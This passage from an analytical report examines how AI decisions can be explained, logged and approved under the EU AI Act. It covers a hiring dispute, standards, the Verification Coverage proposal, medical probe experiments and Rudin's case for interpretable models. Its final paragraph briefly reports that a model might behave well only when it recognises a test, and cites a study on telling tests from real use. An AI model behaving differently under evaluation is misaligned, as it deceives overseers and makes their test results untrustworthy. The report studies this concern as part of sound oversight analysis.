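| Applicant's data as it entered the model | logging required outright only for matches in remote biometric identification |
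| Software versions and intended hardware | required outright in the documentation |
| Installation dates of versions 2 and 3 | documentation must describe changes, but installation dates are an inference |
| What the recruiter saw and did | needed to explain the system's role, but no express duty to record it |
| Explanation method and its settings | left to standards or the provider's choice |

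With all of these, the employer can restore version 1, enter the stored data and check that the score is again 0.48. An attribution or a counterfactual is reliable evidence about the refusal only if the score matches. If the employer has only the installation dates, it can infer that version 1 was running in February, but it can't rerun the decision.

The employer may have deleted the log by October. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to keep logs under its control for at least six months, and activeMind.legal's *Article 19* gives the same minimum for providers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so the applicant could argue that a hiring system needs longer. Data protection law may require earlier deletion. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs under their own sector's rules.

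Article 86 doesn't expressly require a rerun. The employer might comply by telling her that the system scored applications, that the recruiter rejected everyone below 0.50, and that a missing qualification was the main factor. She could understand this explanation and use it to complain. But without version 1 and her original data, nobody could check whether the missing qualification had lowered her score.

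For some systems, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order companies to give it access, explain how the systems work, and keep the data and documents it needs to assess compliance. With some exceptions, it supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Companies that give it incorrect or misleading information risk a fine. If the hiring system fell under the Office, an order in March might have saved version 1, but an order in October would come too late if the provider had already deleted it.

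### Aircraft, cars and machinery

Articles 12 to 14 don't apply directly to a pedestrian detector or an aircraft's traffic detector, because the laws on vehicles and aviation are listed in Section B of Annex I. The parts of the Act that do apply to products under those laws are mostly its rules on classification and real-world testing, and the articles that amend the sectors' own legislation. Sector regulators then write the detailed duties, as EASA is doing with its proposed specifications.

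The amended aviation law requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it adopts rules on AI safety components. The 2026 amendments extended this instruction to more articles of that law. The instruction covers documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity, but not the duty to keep logs for six months or the right to an explanation in Article 86. Aviation's existing rules may well be stricter about records, but any right to an explanation for passengers or crash victims would have to come from other law.

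Machinery joined Section B in 2026, with a stronger instruction. By 2 August 2028, new rules under the machinery law must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its duties on quality management, log retention, post-market monitoring and incident reports. The maker of a factory robot may therefore have clearer duties to keep evidence than the AI Act itself guarantees for a carmaker.

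Medical devices remain in Section A, so the Act and the device rules both apply. The manufacturer can cover both in one set of technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Article 11*. The Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements where a Section A law already gives equivalent protection.

### What the standards still have to settle

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn general duties into technical instructions. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal lists a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

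The standards are late, which the Parliament and Council gave as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties in July 2026. They also told the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay" to help companies comply with the Act and their sector's law together. These are meant to build on the main standards, so a quick solution is unlikely. Without standards, each provider has to decide what "sufficiently transparent" means and whether its logs need a hash.

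*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* suggests a way to make such phrases checkable. Because nobody can directly measure whether a model is interpretable, the paper proposes that engineers replace the interpretability requirement with requirements to save specific records during development, such as "the pipeline shall save the training dataset". An inspector can then check whether each record exists. If they all do, the model meets the interpretability requirement under this proposal.

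The researchers first tried this on a linear regression. They saved the training and test data, the preprocessing steps and the fitted formula. They then rebuilt the model in Excel by removing empty entries, standardising the input and recalculating the line, and got the same formula. This is a strong check because it shows the records are complete enough to reproduce the model.

The second test used a classifier that predicts whether a person has a high income. The researchers couldn't simulate it by hand, so they saved its counterfactuals and used them to map how inputs such as age, education and weekly working hours affect the prediction. The list of required records also included the data, the preprocessing steps and the selected features, but not the classifier. A company could keep every record on the list and still deploy a different classifier from the one that produced the counterfactuals.

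Both tests were small, and the researchers call them proofs of concept. None of the tools they considered could store all the records properly. In the one they used, they had to enter the preprocessing steps as model parameters. Their requirements don't include hashes or signatures, so an inspector couldn't tell whether someone had edited the records later.

A more basic objection is that saving records doesn't make a model understandable. A company could save every weight of a large neural network, pass the inspection and still be unable to explain a single decision. The method works better for checking whether evidence exists than whether an explanation is good.

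That makes it well suited to the hiring dispute. A standard could require the system to log the model's hash with every decision, and the provider to keep each released version for as long as applicants can bring a claim. An inspector could check that the provider had kept version 1 by asking for it and comparing its hash with the one in the February log. A match would show that the file is the one whose hash was logged, but the inspector would still be relying on the logging software to have recorded the hash of the model it actually ran.

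## The proposal to approve uses by verification instead of explanation

An inspector with a logged hash and a stored copy of version 1 could establish which model rejected the job applicant without knowing how the model works. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that regulators should also be able to approve uses of AI without knowing how the models work. Under their proposal, regulators would rely on outside checks and treat insight into a model's workings as one kind of evidence among several.

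They accept that understanding how a model works can make a deployment safer, which they call the open-box principle. The open-box fallacy is to demand that this understanding also decide whether the deployment goes ahead. They consider such understanding unnecessary when someone can check the outputs independently, and insufficient when nobody monitors the system or can withdraw it. For example, a computer can check a formal proof line by line, whatever model wrote it. A hospital could understand a model completely and still use it on types of patients for whom nobody had tested it.

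Few regulators make the demand that Konrad and colleagues criticise. The aviation, vehicle and medical rules described earlier do not require a full account of a model's internal mechanism for approval. The proposal is more original in what it would require instead.

Konrad and colleagues base their argument on the premises that a model's capability varies between similar tasks and that societies have long licensed experts without understanding how they think. They also cite a clinical experiment as evidence that understanding a model may not enable anyone to correct it.

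### Where the 53-point gap comes from

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can recognise hazards in medical messages, using 400 cases, in *Interpretability without actionability*. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, including 132 with a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The other 200 were real messages about American Medicaid patients, and 12 contained a hazard. Three physicians judged every case.

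Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model, wrote an assessment of each case. A program counted a hazard as detected if the assessment contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this measure, the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1 per cent. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity as input, to predict the physicians' verdicts. The probe had an AUC of 0.982. The 53-point gap is this AUC, expressed as 98.2, minus the detection rate of 45.1.

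This subtraction mixes two measures, since AUC measures ranking and 45.1 per cent is the share of hazards detected. Measured by accuracy, the gap is 26 points, with the probe classifying 96.25 per cent of all cases correctly and the model's replies 70.25 per cent. The program also missed replies that recommended contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". When Basu and colleagues corrected for such wording, the model's detection rate rose to 72.9 per cent, which reduced their original gap to 25 points.

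The probe's score also does not prove that the model had identified which cases were hazardous. The probe already scored 0.96 at the first of the model's 28 layers, before most of the processing. It may also have learned to distinguish the sources of the cases, because physicians wrote most of the hazardous cases and most of the harmless ones were real messages. A classifier that used only the source, labelling every physician's case hazardous and every real message harmless, would have an AUC of 0.83. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* cautions that probes detect correlations, not causal variables.

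The attempts to correct the models are better evidence for Konrad and colleagues' point. Basu and colleagues changed the internal activity of two models while they were running: Qwen and Steerling-8B, which is built around 33,732 named concepts. The table shows the main results for each method. For the last two methods, the results are from the strongest setting tested.

| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
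|---|---|---|
| Suppress hazard concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppress random concepts (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Amplify hazard features from a sparse autoencoder (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Push layer 22 towards its state in detected cases (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Push layer 23 towards its state in detected cases (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Even the best method left 60 of 79 hazards undetected. The autoencoder's failure is weak evidence, because the team trained it on only 400 cases. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. Their results are evidence against repairing a model by editing its activity, but they don't settle whether internal evidence could help people check it.

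### Uneven capability

Konrad and colleagues' main evidence for the first premise is a field experiment on management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. AI improved the consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex task, those using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

Capability can also vary within a single use. In Basu and colleagues' physician-written cases, Steerling detected seven of nine paediatric emergencies but none of ten hazards involving medication reconciliation (checking a patient's medicines against earlier lists). Part of this difference may be due to the scoring program, because its phrases suit emergencies better than medication errors.

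The premise is well supported, and it is a good reason to approve particular uses instead of whole models. But a regulator could still require an explanation for each use, so the premise does not rule out explanation as the test. Explanations may also help engineers find where a model's capability ends, as the explanation involving a traffic cone did for the aircraft detector.

The version also matters when performance is uneven. In Han's experiment, later releases departed from the first on different cases, so an approval based on one release's strengths and weaknesses may not suit the next.

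### The comparison with surgeons

To support the second premise, Konrad and colleagues point out that "authorizing a surgeon to practice does not require a theory of her cognition." Hospitals rely on exams, supervised training, records of outcomes, liability and the power to withdraw permission. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises a related argument by Zerilli and colleagues that demanding full explanations from machines may be a double standard, because people often can't explain their own decisions that fully.

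Some physicians and health-policy researchers want to license AI in a similar way. According to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Eric Bressman and colleagues propose exams for AI systems, supervised trials in selected hospitals, annual retests, and boards that could suspend a licence. Penn LDI also reports that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter support licensing, particularly for clinical systems that act without supervision.

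Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, that Utah was the first American state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, and that its medical board wanted the pilot stopped. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, criticises the pilot for letting a company define its own benchmarks. He adds that passing a medical exam is no longer a meaningful test, because a model can answer the questions well and still behave unpredictably in practice.

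His point puts the two premises in tension. An exam can sample a small part of a surgeon's knowledge because people who answer difficult questions correctly can usually answer easier ones. If a model's capability is uneven in unfamiliar ways, the same sample is weaker evidence of how it will perform on untested tasks. Licensing a model therefore requires broader tests and closer monitoring than licensing a person.

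Human licensing also includes an identity check. The Joint Commission's *What are the requirements for verifying practitioner identification?* requires American healthcare organisations to look at an applicant's original photo identification, not a copy. UCLA Health (2007) requires its medical centre to confirm that the applicant is the practitioner named in the credentials. Colleagues would then notice if a stranger turned up to operate. Hospital staff can't recognise a model in this way, and Penn LDI's list of parallels between licensing clinicians and licensing AI includes no equivalent of the photo check.

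One advantage of copying a model over training more surgeons is that evidence about the model applies to every identical copy running in the same environment. But a fault in the model can harm patients in every hospital that uses it at once. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) questions whether credentials are the right institution when technology can standardise expertise at scale.

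The analogy with surgeons is further weakened because a provider can update or replace a model overnight and keep its name, whereas a surgeon's skills usually change gradually. The analogy is still a good argument against requiring a complete explanation of how a model works, but it justifies licensing a model only if someone also checks that the version in use is the licensed one.

### Six components and a minimum

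Konrad and colleagues propose a standard called Verification Coverage. It has six components and applies to one deployment at a time, such as a particular hospital's use of a triage assistant.

| Component | Question | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the actual use falls within the approved purpose? | share of logged requests within that purpose |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs? | a check for each output |
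| Monitoring maturity | Will someone detect failures and changes in performance? | statistically valid monitoring plan |
| Accountability clarity | Who is responsible? | named person or organisation |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | appeal procedure, response times and outcomes |
| Revocation readiness | What would lead to withdrawal, and who would decide? | thresholds and a named decision-maker |

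The checks on outputs fall into three classes. Formal checks, such as a proof checker, give a definite answer within a fixed set of rules. Empirical checks, such as clinical trials, give a probable answer. Social checks, such as an appeal to a review board, suit decisions that affect people's rights.

Each component v_i receives 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 otherwise. The result for deployment d is the lowest value:

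VC_min(d) = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

Suppose the hospital meets the first five requirements but has no procedure for withdrawing its triage assistant. Its profile is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0). The regulator withholds approval because the minimum is 0, even though the average is 5/6. Excellent monitoring can't compensate, because the hospital could learn that the assistant was missing emergencies and still have no agreed way to switch it off. If the hospital met all six requirements, the regulator could consider the deployment but could still refuse it.

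Because every value is 0 or 1, the minimum rule works as a checklist in which every item must be met. Judging what counts as sufficient is difficult. If 93 per cent of requests fall within the approved purpose, someone has to decide whether domain coverage is 1 or 0, and Konrad and colleagues set no general threshold.

### How existing sectors score

Konrad and colleagues also use the components to assess the rules and practices in five sectors. They rate a component H where law, binding procedures or routine practice provides it, M where provision is partial or voluntary, and L where it is minimal or hard to use.

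| Sector | Domain | Verifier | Monitoring | Accountability | Contestability | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | H | H | L | H | M | M |
| Credit | H | M | L | H | H | M |
| Employment | H | M | M | M | M | L |
| Autonomous systems and infrastructure | M | M | H | M | L | M |
| Criminal justice | M | L | L | H | L | L |

Lending does well on contestability because American law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. New York City requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools, but a rejected applicant has no meaningful way to appeal, and no audit result automatically leads to a tool's withdrawal. Autonomous vehicles do well on monitoring because their makers must report certain crashes, but an injured pedestrian has little opportunity to contest how the system behaved.

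Each of the five sectors has at least one L, so the minimum rule would withhold approval in all of them if L counted as 0. Konrad and colleagues don't specify how to convert the letters into numbers. They describe the scores as illustrative, and a careful hospital could do better than its sector. Medicine's L for monitoring depends heavily on the 9.0 per cent figure for post-market studies, which covers only what approval summaries report.

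### Is the approved model the one running?

None of the six components requires proof that the approved model is the one in use. Konrad and colleagues include cryptographic checks among their formal verifiers, but only to check outputs. A hospital's triage assistant could therefore receive a score of 1 on all six components and keep those scores on record after the provider had replaced the model.

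How much this matters depends on the verifier. A proof checker that examines every output will reject an invalid proof from the replacement just as it would from the original. But if approval depends on a clinical trial, the results cover only the version the researchers tested.

Monitoring might eventually reveal the replacement. Suppose the approved assistant misses 5 per cent of hazards and the new one misses 10 per cent. If the hospital reviews 150 hazards and raises an alarm at 13 misses, it has about a 75 per cent chance of noticing the change, with a false-alarm rate just under 4 per cent. Six per cent of Basu and colleagues' real messages contained a hazard. At that rate, clinicians would have to check about 2,500 messages to find 150 hazards, and the new assistant would miss 15 of those hazards on average. The hospital could detect a changed file before it handled any messages by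 comparing the installed file's hash with the approved one.

A seventh component could require current evidence that the approved model, preprocessing and settings are the ones running. If a hospital rented its assistant from a provider that couldn't show which version it was running, the hospital would have the profile (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0), with an average of 0.86 but again a minimum of 0. The hospital could ask for attested execution, run the model itself or choose another provider. Updates would need a new approval unless the original one had covered them.

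This component shouldn't always require cryptography. An aircraft maker with reliable configuration management may have good enough evidence without a zero-knowledge proof, and requiring one would exclude its system for little benefit. The evidence would also make the reasons given under contestability more useful, because an applicant could establish which model those reasons were supposed to describe.

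*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a cryptographically verifiable certificate for approved deployments. To identify the running model, the certificate would have to include the model's hash, and someone would have to compare that hash with that of the installed file.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also rejects approving an opaque model based on explanations added to it, but she recommends that organisations use directly interpretable models wherever they perform as well as opaque ones.

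Her main example is COMPAS, the proprietary system whose risk scores American courts use. It takes more than 130 factors into account. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as a model with three rules, which predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these applies:

- he is a man aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
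- the person has more than three prior offences.

The simpler model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff enter 1 per cent of factors incorrectly and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 factors will contain at least one error, compared with about 3 per cent of forms that ask only for age, sex and prior offences.

Rudin also uses COMPAS to show how an explanation can describe the wrong model. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the system with a linear model that used race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that a model can closely imitate another's predictions while using different features, so ProPublica's explanation described its own approximation rather than the system courts were using.

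Published rules even let people check which model is running. A 30-year-old with one prior offence can see that the three rules do not predict an arrest. If the court's software predicts one, it has used incorrect data or different rules. Agreement in a single case proves little, but every defendant can make the same check without the provider's help.

Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Verification Coverage doesn't require this comparison, so a system like COMPAS could meet all six of its requirements even if a model with only three rules worked equally well. Adding Rudin's weaker requirement would make companies show how much accuracy, if any, they gain by using an opaque model.

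Her case is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as age and prior offences. It is harder to apply to the aircraft detector, whose input is millions of pixels. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of interpretable models in medicine, considers a hypothetical choice between an interpretable model that detects 75 per cent of cardiac arrests and an opaque one that detects 85 per cent. It argues that such gaps often result from too little investment in interpretable methods. That may be true, but a hospital choosing today would still have to weigh detecting ten more arrests in every hundred against the benefits of a model it can understand.

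Interpretable models may need explanations too. *No silver bullet* argues that an explanation read directly from a decision tree can include many unnecessary conditions. It recommends finding an explanation with no unnecessary conditions, which software can do quickly for decision trees.

### What investigators and affected people need

In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) identify six purposes of explanation: clarity, compliance, confidence, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement. A regulator may want an overall account of the model before approving it, whereas an accident investigator needs to know what happened in one case. McDermid and colleagues think some critical uses may require interpretable models. Unlike Rudin, however, they would accept a more powerful opaque model if explanation methods could still support an investigation.

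Two neural networks trained on the ventilator data from the weaning study were 86.5 and 87.1 per cent accurate. DeepLIFT gave age and gender almost no importance in the first network but more in the second. This difference, which the accuracy figures don't show, gives a regulator a reason to investigate whether the second network is biased, though it doesn't prove that it is.

Verification can serve some of the six purposes. For example, test results can justify confidence, and records can show compliance. But if a ventilator model recommends removing a patient's tube too early, an investigator can't determine what went wrong from the model's error rate. Monitoring can detect a rise in such errors, and revoking approval can stop them, but engineers need to find the cause before they can repair the system.

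A person who contests a decision also needs to know what to dispute. Konrad and colleagues accept this, since their contestability component requires reasons. Where that component is compulsory, approval still requires some form of explanation. The evidence they suggest covers the appeal procedure, its speed and its outcomes, but not whether the reasons accurately reflect how the model made the decision.

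*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that opacity undermines legitimate authority even when a system is accurate, because people must be able to recognise that those with power over them are using it rightfully. On this view, a court can't justify an opaque sentencing tool just by showing that it predicts well. McDermid and colleagues add that a technical explanation can't provide the justification either, and that the people who built and chose the system have to provide it.

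Konrad and colleagues also concede that inspecting a model's internals may be necessary to detect deceptive objectives, because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. They cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished test transcripts from transcripts of real use with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Proof that the tested model is still running wouldn't solve this problem, since the same model could behave differently outside the test. An inspector would have to examine the model's internals, and would then need evidence that the model she examined was the one in use.
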